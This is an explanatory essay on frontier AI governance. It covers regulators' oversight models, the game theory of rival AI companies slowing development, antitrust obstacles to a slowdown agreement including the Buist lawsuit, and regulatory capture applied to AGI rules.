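Both industries had a federal regulator, so having one can't explain the difference. The NRC had its own people on site and could find things out for itself. The FAA depended on Boeing to tell it which changes mattered, so when Boeing kept quiet, the FAA didn't know what to ask. In frontier AI, the American government is in a weaker position than the FAA was, because its testing center relies on the companies' cooperation and the accord doesn't entitle it to any reports.

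Who employs the inspectors also matters. INPO's inspectors worked for a different company from the one they inspected, while Boeing's relied on their own managers for promotions. METR's embedded evaluators are closer to INPO's inspectors, because METR pays them. But if a company ignores them, they have no regulator like the NRC to turn to.

Nuclear operators had little reason to hide good ideas from one another, because most were regional monopolies that didn't compete for customers. Boeing, by contrast, was competing with Airbus, and that competition shaped the decision about pilot training. The AI companies compete even more intensely, and Anthropic redacted evidence about safety partly to keep it from rivals.

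Inspectors also need to know what good practice looks like. By 1979 engineers had run commercial reactors for two decades, so INPO could compare a bad plant with a good one. No AI company can yet serve as the good example, as OpenAI's chief scientist effectively conceded in September. An evaluator can still check whether a company has secured its test environments or listened to its staff, and such checks would have helped in 2026.

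AI companies share some of the nuclear industry's fear of one another's accidents. The Hugging Face breach, like Three Mile Island, killed nobody, but it brought political pressure on companies that had nothing to do with it. The four layers of the accord are a plausible start on an AI equivalent of INPO, the nuclear industry's own safety body. To create an equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Congress would have to give a public body the power to read the evaluators' unredacted reports and to halt a company's work. That would be far easier than writing a complete safety code for AI.

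The companies would still compete with each other. A regulator can punish a company for hiding a problem, but a company that reports one and slows down to fix it will still fall behind any rival that keeps going. Preventing that would take either a law that binds all the companies or an agreement among them.

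## Can rival companies agree to slow down?

The leaders of several AI companies say development should slow, yet their companies keep racing. Axios called their position a "classic prisoner's dilemma", a game theory puzzle in which two people who each act in their own interest end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

### A game with two companies

Suppose companies A and B each have to choose between slowing down and racing. The table shows how well each does, with made-up numbers that combine profit and safety.

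| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Company A does better by racing, whatever B does. If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed.

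A promise to slow doesn't change this, because each company still gains by breaking it, but a penalty can. Suppose a regulator catches a racing company with probability p and imposes a penalty worth 2. Against a rival that slows, racing now brings 4 − 2p on average, while slowing brings 3. Against a rival that races, racing brings 2 − 2p on average, while slowing brings 1. Slowing is better in both cases if p is greater than one half. If p is 0.75, for example, racing brings an average of 2.5 against a rival that slows and 0.5 against one that races, so both companies slow and neither is penalized.

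The size of the penalty matters as much as the chance of detection. Racing is worth 1 more than slowing, so the average penalty has to be larger than 1 to make slowing the better choice. A penalty of 1 or less would fail even if the regulator caught every offender. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is probably tiny compared with the value of a lead in AI.

Unlike the players in this game, real companies make this choice repeatedly. If each company slows only as long as the other does, a company that breaks the arrangement gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, since both then race. Cheating is worthwhile only if the company values all the later rounds together less than the current one. This is how rivals sometimes cooperate without a regulator. But a company may believe that whoever automates AI research first will stay ahead for good, in which case it would treat the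 choice as a single round. Each company also has to notice when the other is racing, which is hard because much of the racing happens with unreleased models.

The numbers are debatable too. A company that races alone might cause a disaster that hurts the company. If that danger cuts the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.5, a company would rather slow if it trusts its rival to slow too, but it would still race if its rival raced. Economists call this an assurance game. Companies in this game need evidence that their rivals will slow more than they need punishments for racing. The leaders of the AI companies often talk as if they were in an assurance game, but this is weak evidence that they are, because a company that intends to race also benefits from persuading its rivals to slow.

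There are also more than two companies, some of them in other countries, and the game ignores everyone who doesn't run one.

### What the companies have said

Employees of the leading companies described much the same problem in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement asking Washington to help build the tools for a slowdown. They wrote that society might need "the option to buy time" but that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" its work, and that nobody yet had the technical or governance tools to slow the whole frontier at once. They were specifically concerned about automated AI development, in which AI does AI research.

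By August 2 the statement had 1,324 signatures, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026). The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. These people know the competitive pressure firsthand, but it is also a convenient excuse for not slowing down. Another signer, John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government got involved.

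Amodei proposed something similar on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and his rivals responded within hours. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right." Altman also agreed and promised that OpenAI would take the first step in Amodei's plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward and connected it to an industry standards body he had proposed in July. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Altman also told employees OpenAI was considering slowing down.

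None of this set a timetable or a limit. The first step of Amodei's plan was to bring in outside evaluators, which a company can do even if its competitors don't.

### Why an agreement may be illegal

AI companies deciding whether to slow down face the same problem as two gas stations deciding whether to keep their prices high. Both stations would earn more if they could trust each other to do it, and drivers are better off because the stations can't. Antitrust law is meant to keep rivals from coordinating in this way.

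Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a federal law from 1890, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, if the agreement has no purpose besides reducing competition. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing harm to competition against benefits such as a better product. An agreement to release weaker models or delay releases looks a lot like a limit on output.

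A good motive may not protect rival companies from antitrust law if they agree to slow down. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose ethics code barred members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to shoddy, dangerous buildings. The court replied that Congress had already decided in favor of competition, so the engineers couldn't defend the ban by arguing that competition was harmful in their profession.

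Antitrust enforcers have also challenged an alleged agreement to slow innovation. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, accusing them of using their cooperation on pollution controls, which dated from the 1950s, to delay the new equipment. They settled without admitting guilt. The carmakers allegedly delayed a safety improvement, whereas the AI companies want time to add safeguards. But a court might struggle to distinguish the two kinds of agreement at the time, particularly if the companies hold all the technical evidence.

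The AI companies can defend a common safety standard under the rule of reason by arguing that it improves the product, because customers want models that don't break into other people's computers. That argument works better for an agreement on how to test models than for one on how fast to improve them.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, which restrains both output and quality. They want an injunction and triple damages, the usual award for a successful antitrust plaintiff.

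Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs don't argue that the safety concerns are fake. They also accept that each company may slow down by itself. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they object to the "shortcut" of replacing each company's own responsibility with collective restraint. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, shares the fear of losing control of AI and thinks private deals between the most powerful companies make that loss of control more likely.

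Their evidence is almost all public. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the replies from Musk, Altman and Hassabis as the acceptance. The essay supports their argument because Amodei called for "industry-wide coordination" and wrote that it would let companies slow down without losing their commercial advantage. They also cite the July statement and a working group that they say had met regularly since then. On September 15, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

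Stan considers another sequence of events central to the case. Amodei wrote that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for one. The plaintiffs argue that the companies therefore knew they were taking a legal risk and went ahead anyway. But Altman, as quoted in the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), was talking about starting "the work of providing this confidence" in AI safety. He could have meant outside evaluators or shared tests, which are much easier to defend than a joint limit on progress.

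A public offer can still cause legal trouble. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons. Its chief executive had used a call with investors to propose ending a price war with the company's only rival. The rival never accepted, but the commission treated the proposal itself as unlawful.

The plaintiffs have no internal documents or confidential witnesses, though, and several executives can endorse an idea without agreeing to act on it. Courts have long required more than similar behavior to prove an agreement, because competitors may all respond to the same facts in the same way. Regular meetings between the companies help the plaintiffs only if the participants discussed how fast to improve their models.

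The plaintiffs have even more trouble showing that consumers have suffered. Nobody's subscription price went up. They claim instead that subscribers pay the same price for a product that improves more slowly than it would have under competition, which they call a "quality-adjusted overcharge". Levine (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that they concede the effect hasn't yet shown up in products, because the alleged agreement dates from September and a model takes months to develop. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October as before won't help them either. The plaintiffs could answer that progress would have been faster still without the alleged agreement, but then they would have to estimate how good Claude would have been and what that version would have been worth to a subscriber.

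This problem affects their claim for damages more than their request for an injunction, which requires only a threat of harm. A court could refuse them any money and still order the companies to stop coordinating.

As of October 3, the companies had not responded to the complaint and the court had not certified a class. The responses were due on October 14 and 15, and the court scheduled the first case conference for December 23. Meanwhile, even a weak case can affect the companies' behavior, since their lawyers may tell them not to discuss anything that resembles a slowdown.

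### The request for an exemption

Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" and said officials wouldn't need to take part in the conversations. The companies seem to have asked for more. The legal news service Law360 reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together.

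The administration's worry about a moat, meaning something that keeps competitors from catching up, is serious even if its own record on AI safety is poor. Companies that agree on how fast everyone may go can protect their lead, and an antitrust exemption would prevent customers from suing over the agreement. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the companies' sincerity because they were asking for safety regulation and an antitrust shield at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. But the two requests are compatible, because a law could take years and an exemption would let the companies act in the meantime.

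Critics outside the administration agree with it on this point. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and want structured safety talks instead. Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also opposed a formal exemption. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the major developers had already shown that their incentives don't favor safety, and wanted the government to regulate them in advance. Only one respondent was clearly open to a formal exemption, arguing that explicit coordination without an exemption or guidance would be a slippery slope.

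The best argument for an exemption is that antitrust law protects customers, while the people most at risk from frontier AI may not be customers. A subscriber might gain from a faster race that endangers everyone else. If one company can't slow down alone and Congress won't act, forbidding an agreement leaves nobody able to slow the race. Fear of lawsuits may also discourage useful, legal cooperation, as one expert who opposed an exemption acknowledged.

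The best argument against an antitrust exemption is that the companies would decide how much competition the public gets, and outsiders couldn't easily tell a necessary delay from a profitable one. An exemption would also legalize a promise to slow down without adding a penalty for breaking it, so companies would still have an incentive to break it. If Congress grants an exemption, it should probably cover only the exchange of safety information and leave any limit on speed to public officials.

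According to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, some senators tried a smaller version earlier in 2026, securing a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill. Congress set a precedent in a 2015 cybersecurity law, which protects companies from antitrust suits when they share information about threats.

### Slowing down without a private deal

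A company can always slow down by itself, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Nobody can sue over that under Section 1, because there is no agreement. But as in the game, the company gives up part of its lead and can't be sure that anyone will follow. Amodei hopes that a good example will spread. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that by racing to stay in front, Anthropic also pushes its rivals to race. He also notes that Amodei admits a company can set a good example from second place.

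A government mandate best addresses both the companies' incentives and antitrust law. Companies that obey a statute aren't conspiring, and the statute can include a penalty large enough to change their incentives. Companies can also lobby for one together, because the courts protect joint requests to the government even if the resulting law would reduce competition. The July statement was such a request, which makes it difficult for the plaintiffs in *Buist* to use as evidence. The obstacle to a mandate is political, as Trump has dismissed efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", according to the Associated Press.

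The government could help without a new law. Many experts surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce favored guidance from the antitrust agencies, which is easier to change than a statute. Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a "business review letter" stating whether the department intends to challenge the plan. In 2020 the department used such a letter to let rival drug companies share information about their capacity to make Covid-19 antibody treatments, as long as they didn't discuss prices. But a letter binds only the department, so private plaintiffs like those in *Buist* could still sue.

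The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It gives companies a defense against antitrust suits, including private ones, when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervises for national defense. The government used the act during the pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. To approve an agreement to slow down, officials would have to accept that a slowdown serves national defense, and the present administration tends to think the opposite.

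Standard-setting bodies are the most familiar way for competitors to cooperate on safety. Engineers from rival companies already agree on rules for wiring and car parts, and courts generally accept this if the process is open and the standard has technical merit. A shared test for dangerous behavior could delay a model that fails it without limiting how fast the whole industry moves. The standards authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are planning could work this way.

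Standards bodies are easy to abuse, though. In the early 1980s, American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wires, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential fire-safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic, and won by four votes. The Supreme Court later let an antitrust verdict against the largest maker of steel conduit stand. A 2004 law limits the damages that standards organizations may have to pay, but it doesn't cover the companies that take part. An AI standards body would carry less legal risk and be harder to abuse if the leading companies couldn't outvote everyone else on it.

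## Is regulatory capture a serious worry for AGI?

The steel companies packed an association to keep plastic pipe out of a safety code, using a safety rule against a competitor. Economists have studied such behavior for decades, and people on every side of the AI debate accuse their opponents of it. Some fear that a strict law would leave AGI to the three or four companies able to comply, while others fear that those companies will make sure any law is too weak to matter. Both groups call this regulatory capture, but the two problems need opposite remedies.

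### What an industry wants from government

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves, and that it is "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. His argument starts from the government's power to force people to do things, which companies lack. An industry can use that power to collect subsidies, keep newcomers out, hold back substitute products or fix prices.

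Cash is less useful to an industry than it looks, because a subsidy attracts new companies that take a share of it. When Stigler was writing, American limits on oil imports cost the public about $5 billion a year in higher prices. He estimated that the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash, except that the refiners would have had to split the money with every new refinery. He therefore predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control who could enter it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new major carrier to start since the board's creation in 1938.

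Stigler was sure that voters would have rejected the oil quotas in a referendum. But voters don't get a referendum on every policy, so they elect representatives to decide for them. Few people will study a quota that costs them perhaps $25 a year each, while a refiner with millions at stake will study it closely.

Stigler's best evidence came from limits on truck weight. In the early 1930s every state had them, supposedly to protect the roads. Stigler found that the limits were stricter in states where railroads carried freight over short distances, which is where trucks competed with them most. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more, and so competed with the train, even though the same load would have done no more damage to the road in one case than in the other.

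People now treat Stigler's article as the founding text of capture theory, though the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler's theory doesn't explain why the public so often likes the rules that industries want. Bruce Yandle, another economist, joined a federal council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, expecting to teach the regulators some economics. He found that many already knew it. He was more surprised that people in the regulated industries sometimes worried he would get rid of costly rules.

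In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle explained this using the laws that closed bars on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because they shut down the competition. Regulators were content too, since a closing law is easy to administer. Yandle thought such alliances did best when the public was worried about a problem like alcohol, because the profitable rule then had a respectable purpose.

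The Baptists were right that alcohol harmed people, and a bootlegger's support for a law is no evidence about whether it reduces drinking. Likewise, an AI company with a lead over its rivals may profit from a safety law that would also make people safer. Some companies could be both Baptist and bootlegger. Anthropic's leaders have warned about AI risk since they founded the company, and they also run one of the few businesses that could easily afford to comply with a strict licensing system.

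### Rules that exclude and rules that do too little

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss think people diagnose capture far too readily. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss 2014) defines it as an industry deliberately and consistently turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. To prove capture, you have to say what the public interest would have required and show that policy moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted. You also have to show that the industry pushed for the change effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of it. A rule can benefit an industry without being the result of capture.

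Much of the older evidence fails this test. In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that regulated railroads. He predicted that the new federal commission would come to take the railroads' view and would protect them from harsher laws. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss note that the letter proves only that one interested observer expected this to happen.

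They also argue that Stigler's generation worried about only one form of capture, in which a regulator protects an industry from new competitors, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did. A captured regulator can also leave an industry alone by writing weak rules or not enforcing them. Carpenter and Moss call this "corrosive capture", and in the same book's conclusion, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, they judge that it is now probably considerably more common than efforts to expand regulation.

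The remedy depends on the kind of capture. If a rule shuts out rivals, lawmakers should simplify it or exempt small companies. If a rule is too weak, they should tighten it, and an exemption could make things worse. A single law can have both faults. For example, a safety law that requires hundreds of pages of documents that nobody reads would burden a small developer without making a large one any safer.

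A good rule can also exclude rivals without any capture. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Drug companies have to prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which large firms can afford much more easily than small ones. The banking reforms of 2010 were supposed to make banks safer, but their costs drove many smaller banks out of the business.

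Other groups can capture a regulator too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses this as an argument against a central AI agency. Advanced AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, and they might press such an agency to protect their jobs in the name of safety. But private regulators may not avoid capture either. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which proposes that governments license private companies to regulate AI developers, admits that those companies would sell their services to the developers and might help them cheat.

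### What studies of AI policy have found

Capture is a plausible danger in AI. Dickinson lists the conditions that encourage it: rapid innovation, an industry that knows much more than its regulators, and resources concentrated in a few companies. Frontier AI has all of these. It is harder to establish whether capture has happened, and researchers have approached the question in three ways.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts mainly feared that capture would leave the country with no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized certain goals. Fifteen experts mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing what officials discuss, as a way companies gain influence. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten the capture of academic research, and nine the management of information. Seven mentioned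 the media, and seven mentioned the social status of people in the industry.

The experts gave these informed opinions before most of the laws in this debate existed. A count of 15 out of 17 shows that experts in 2024 agreed about where to look for regulatory capture, but it doesn't measure how often companies succeed at it.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to hyping a technology, and searched for them in 100 news articles. Researchers had collected 25 of the articles because they were about industry influence. The other 75 were Reuters stories sampled from coverage around three global AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Two people read each article separately and then resolved their disagreements.

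They recorded 249 instances and found at least one in all but 11 of the Reuters stories. Attempts to shape public debate were the most common kind, followed by companies breaking or stretching existing laws. The most frequent justification was that regulation stifles innovation.

The numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Before discussing their answers, the two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles, and in 35 they had no mechanism in common. The choice of articles also mattered a great deal, since lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles that the researchers had collected but in only 3% of the Reuters stories. Much of what they counted would not be capture by Carpenter and Moss's definition, because a company that breaks a privacy law or exaggerates what its product can do hasn't changed any rule. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to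 measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, and one of the researchers repeats in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* that they can't draw a causal link. The study is more useful as a catalog of tactics to watch for.

The third study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), tested the suspicion that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information that nobody else can match. It used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and found almost the opposite. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten. Civil society groups and government bodies also cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited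 research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

Businesses didn't cite their own work unusually often, either. More than half of all self-citations came from 38 commenters, only 10 of which were businesses. Trade associations, which usually speak for industry, cited more laws and government documents than individual companies did, so companies may leave the formal argument to them.

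This counts against one route to capture, but companies have others. A firm that can meet officials privately has less need for citations in a public comment. Citations also don't show whom officials listened to. Tran and colleagues describe earlier work by political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and others that found well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules.

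New York's RAISE Act comes closer to a real case of capture than anything in these studies. Governor Hochul's changes weakened the bill, which suited the industry groups that had campaigned against it. If the original would have made people safer at a reasonable cost, the case meets most of what Carpenter and Moss require, but it still lacks evidence that lobbying caused the changes. Hochul also wanted a law that matched California's, and Trump was threatening states that regulated AI, so she might have weakened the bill without any lobbying.

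### Lobbying and campaign money

The leading companies have only recently become regular lobbyists. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic also reported about $3 million in 2025. Meta reported roughly $26 million that year, though much of its lobbying had nothing to do with AI.

Campaign money has grown faster. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), favors rapid development and light regulation. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). In June WYSU (2026) reported that it had raised more than $75 million and spent $23.5 million of that on dozens of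 races. The two totals probably don't cover the same groups and pledges. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that the main committee alone still had $31.5 million at the end of June.

Supporters of AI safety rules also have substantial funding. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports such rules and has ties to three super PACs. In July the group announced $15 million to help a dozen Republican members of Congress, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Two Democratic operatives started another super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, in June, with backing from union members and AI safety researchers.

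By late June, the pro-safety groups had spent nearly $28 million, compared with $22 million from "pro-innovation" groups (Fortune, 2026). These figures predate the most expensive months of the campaign, but they suggest that the industry is not united in buying a single policy. They also make Anthropic's position awkward, because a company that pays to elect supporters of regulation is doing what Stigler would expect of an incumbent, whatever its reasons.

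After 35 elections, Fortune concluded that AI companies were getting very little in return for their political spending. But such spending has purposes besides winning seats. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had helped lead the push for the RAISE Act. It opposed him largely because he had wanted a stronger act than the one Hochul signed, which the group supported. Most of that money probably came too late to influence Hochul, but it could have a larger effect on the next legislator who considers sponsoring such a bill. That effect would not appear in a count of wins and losses. Political scientists also have a model of this, in which officials who want to serve the public hold back because an industry threatens to retaliate.

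### Does capture matter less when the subject is AGI?

Supporters of strict AGI rules have several replies to the warning about regulatory capture. Each has some merit, but is weaker than it first appears.

One argument against worrying about regulatory capture is that training a frontier model costs so much that only a handful of companies can do it, so a license would exclude few rivals that the price of computing power hadn't already excluded. This is mostly true of companies trying to build the most capable model, but much less true of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and run. Open-weight models can limit what the leading companies charge even if they aren't the best.

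Suppose a law required every developer to be able to shut down all copies of a dangerous model. That would be a sensible precaution against losing control of the model, but it would also effectively ban open weights, since developers can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Companies that sell access to closed models would no longer face their cheapest competition, so they and safety advocates could both support the law in good conscience. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the danger from that class of model justified the ban, and they shouldn't rely on the companies selling closed models for the answer.

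Cost barriers also tend to fall, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power. A model that only three companies can afford to build this year may be within reach of many more a few years later, whereas a legal barrier stays until someone repeals it. Concentration is also a poor reason to worry less about capture, because a few companies can organize a lobbying campaign more easily than many can.

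Another reply is that the new laws spare small firms, as California's and New York's do with their $500 million revenue threshold. This fits Stigler's observation that small firms get more from politics than their size would suggest. Under the oil quotas, for example, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day, and the largest only 3.8%.

A threshold protects start-ups, but a company that might challenge Anthropic or OpenAI will have to cross it. If complying costs $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company that has just reached $500 million, and 0.01% for one with $50 billion. At 1% the burden is real but hardly prohibitive, and disclosure laws probably cost less than that. A license that took two years to get would be a bigger obstacle, because a challenger could run out of money while it waited. A threshold can also leave the public unprotected,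 because a developer might find a way to build a dangerous model with less computing power than the law specifies.

A third reply is that the big companies mostly oppose regulation, which would be strange if regulation were a plot to help them. There is good evidence of this opposition. In 2023, while Sam Altman was publicly calling for AI regulation, Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to keep its general-purpose models out of the AI Act's high-risk category. But the companies' opposition only eases the worry that rules will be used to exclude rivals. If they fight safety laws and win, the result is the corrosive capture that Wei's experts feared most. The companies are also divided. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, while other firms' money has gone to candidates who favor lighter rules.

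The last reply is that if a rule prevents a catastrophe, it matters little that it also makes chatbots more expensive. That is right about prices, but AGI may be worth far more than the chatbot business. A company that controlled the only systems able to do most cognitive work could displace whole industries, and it might gain more political influence than any regulator could resist. A rule about who may build AGI could therefore determine who holds that power. That risk isn't minor, though some people would accept it because they consider a few well-watched companies safer than many careless ones.

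High stakes also make capture more worthwhile for the companies. A favorable rule that raised Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation by a tenth of one percent would be worth $1.5 billion, about 30 times what all the AI super PACs had spent by late June.

The disclosure laws that states have passed so far seem much more likely to be too weak than to exclude rivals. The risk of exclusion would be greater under a licensing system or a ban with exceptions for approved companies.

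### When industry complains of capture

Accusing someone of capture is also a good way to defeat a rule. In a 2023 essay, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's story to AI, casting the people who worry about AI risk as Baptists and executives who would profit from barriers to entry as bootleggers. His firm later helped fund Leading the Future. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser and another venture capitalist, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws. More recently, Law360 reported that the administration had dismissed the companies' request for an antitrust exemption as "moat-digging".

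Carpenter and Moss describe this habit among economists too. Stigler and many of his followers moved quickly from finding capture to recommending deregulation, as if no regulator could resist an industry. One well-known 2002 article compared countries' rules for starting a business and found no visible social benefit from the strict ones. One of the economists who wrote it then helped set up a World Bank program that encouraged governments to remove such rules. Some of those rules may well have deserved to be removed. But the argument now left out the possibility that a rule might be partly captured and still useful.

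An investor who profits from light regulation may still be right that a rival wants heavy regulation for selfish reasons, so the accusation deserves the same test as any other claim of capture. It is weak against California's SB 53, because it is hard to see which competitor a disclosure law for large developers has kept out. It would be much stronger against a system in which the leading companies helped decide who could train a frontier model.

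The remedy a critic proposes can also indicate whether capture is their real objection. A critic worried about start-ups could ask for a higher threshold or a shorter form, and one who distrusts the regulator could ask for a regulator with its own experts. A critic who would accept only having no rule at all may be objecting to something other than capture.

### A break-even test

Even a captured rule may be better than nothing. Moss and Carpenter call capture "weak" if the rule still does more good than harm, and "strong" if the public would be better off without it. They suspect strong capture is rare. A rule is worth having if the amount it reduces the probability of a loss, multiplied by the size of that loss, is greater than the harm the rule does.

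Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, and a rule to help prevent it would do 5, including paperwork, delay and higher prices. If the rule lowers the chance of the catastrophe by one percentage point, it prevents 10 units of expected harm and is worth having. If the industry gets the rule weakened until it lowers the chance by only 0.3 points, it prevents 3 units and does more harm than good. The rule breaks even at half a point, so it can lose up to half of its original effect and still be worth having.

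| Version of the rule | Risk removed (percentage points) | Benefit | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As intended | 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Somewhat weakened | 0.6 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Badly weakened | 0.3 | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| Full strength, but shuts out rivals | 1 | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| Badly weakened, and cancels state rules that removed 0.5 points | −0.2 | −2 | 5 | −7 |
| Badly weakened, with a possible loss of 10,000 | 0.3 | 30 | 5 | 25 |

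The third and fourth rows have the same net value for opposite reasons. Repealing either rule would be better than leaving it alone, but repairing it would be better still. Restoring the weakened rule to full strength would raise its net value from −2 to 5, while repeal would raise it only to 0.

The fifth row, which leaves out any costs of the state rules, represents a real risk in Washington. A weak federal law that is harmless by itself could still do damage by overriding stronger state laws. There is a precedent in banking, where two federal regulators ruled in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws didn't apply to the banks they supervised. Carpenter and Moss give this as an example of how federal rules can be used to weaken regulation. The draft testing bill in Congress would override many state AI laws, so its value depends partly on what it would replace.

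The last row contains the strongest argument for not worrying about capture. When the possible loss is large enough, even a badly weakened rule is worth having. But a larger possible loss also makes it much more important to fight the weakening. In this case, weakening the rule reduces its net value to the public by 70, from 95 to 25. With the smaller loss, the same weakening reduced it by only 7.

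Nobody can measure a change of 0.3 percentage points in the chance of something that has never happened, so the test can't settle an argument about a particular law. And if the loss is nearly infinite, any rule passes the test as long as someone claims that it helps a little. It then makes more sense to compare the rule with the best one that a legislature might actually pass than with doing nothing.

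### Safeguards, and how well they work

Moss and Carpenter compare capture to a chronic disease that governments have to manage. They review many defenses, mostly from American agencies, and giving regulators their own expertise has the best evidence. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar, studied three public health agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration, that had kept some independence from the industries they regulate. The federal agency responsible for firearms had much less independence from gun dealers. One difference was that the health agencies had developed their own scientific expertise, and the reputation they earned from it made them harder to pressure.

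The political scientist Nolan McCarty concluded that in complicated industries such as finance, an honest regulator who doesn't understand the industry has to rely on it for information, and the resulting rules may look captured even if nobody has done anything improper. He suggested giving regulators training and careers that don't depend on the industry. This seems especially relevant to frontier AI, where the people best able to judge a model usually work for the company that built it or could earn far more if they did.

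Another popular remedy is to divide power among several agencies so that a company has to win over all of them. This makes sense if the danger is a corrupt bargain. But if the danger is regulators' ignorance, splitting a small group of experts among three agencies would leave each agency more dependent on the companies.

Publicity has a decent record against regulatory capture. After the contamination at Love Canal in New York became national news, Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste in 1980 despite fierce opposition from the chemical industry. Mine safety regulators have been more aggressive after widely reported disasters. The drawback is that somebody has to be harmed first. Publishing test results and reports of near misses could create some of the same pressure earlier. That is one reason to regret that the federal AI testing center has stopped releasing its safety findings.

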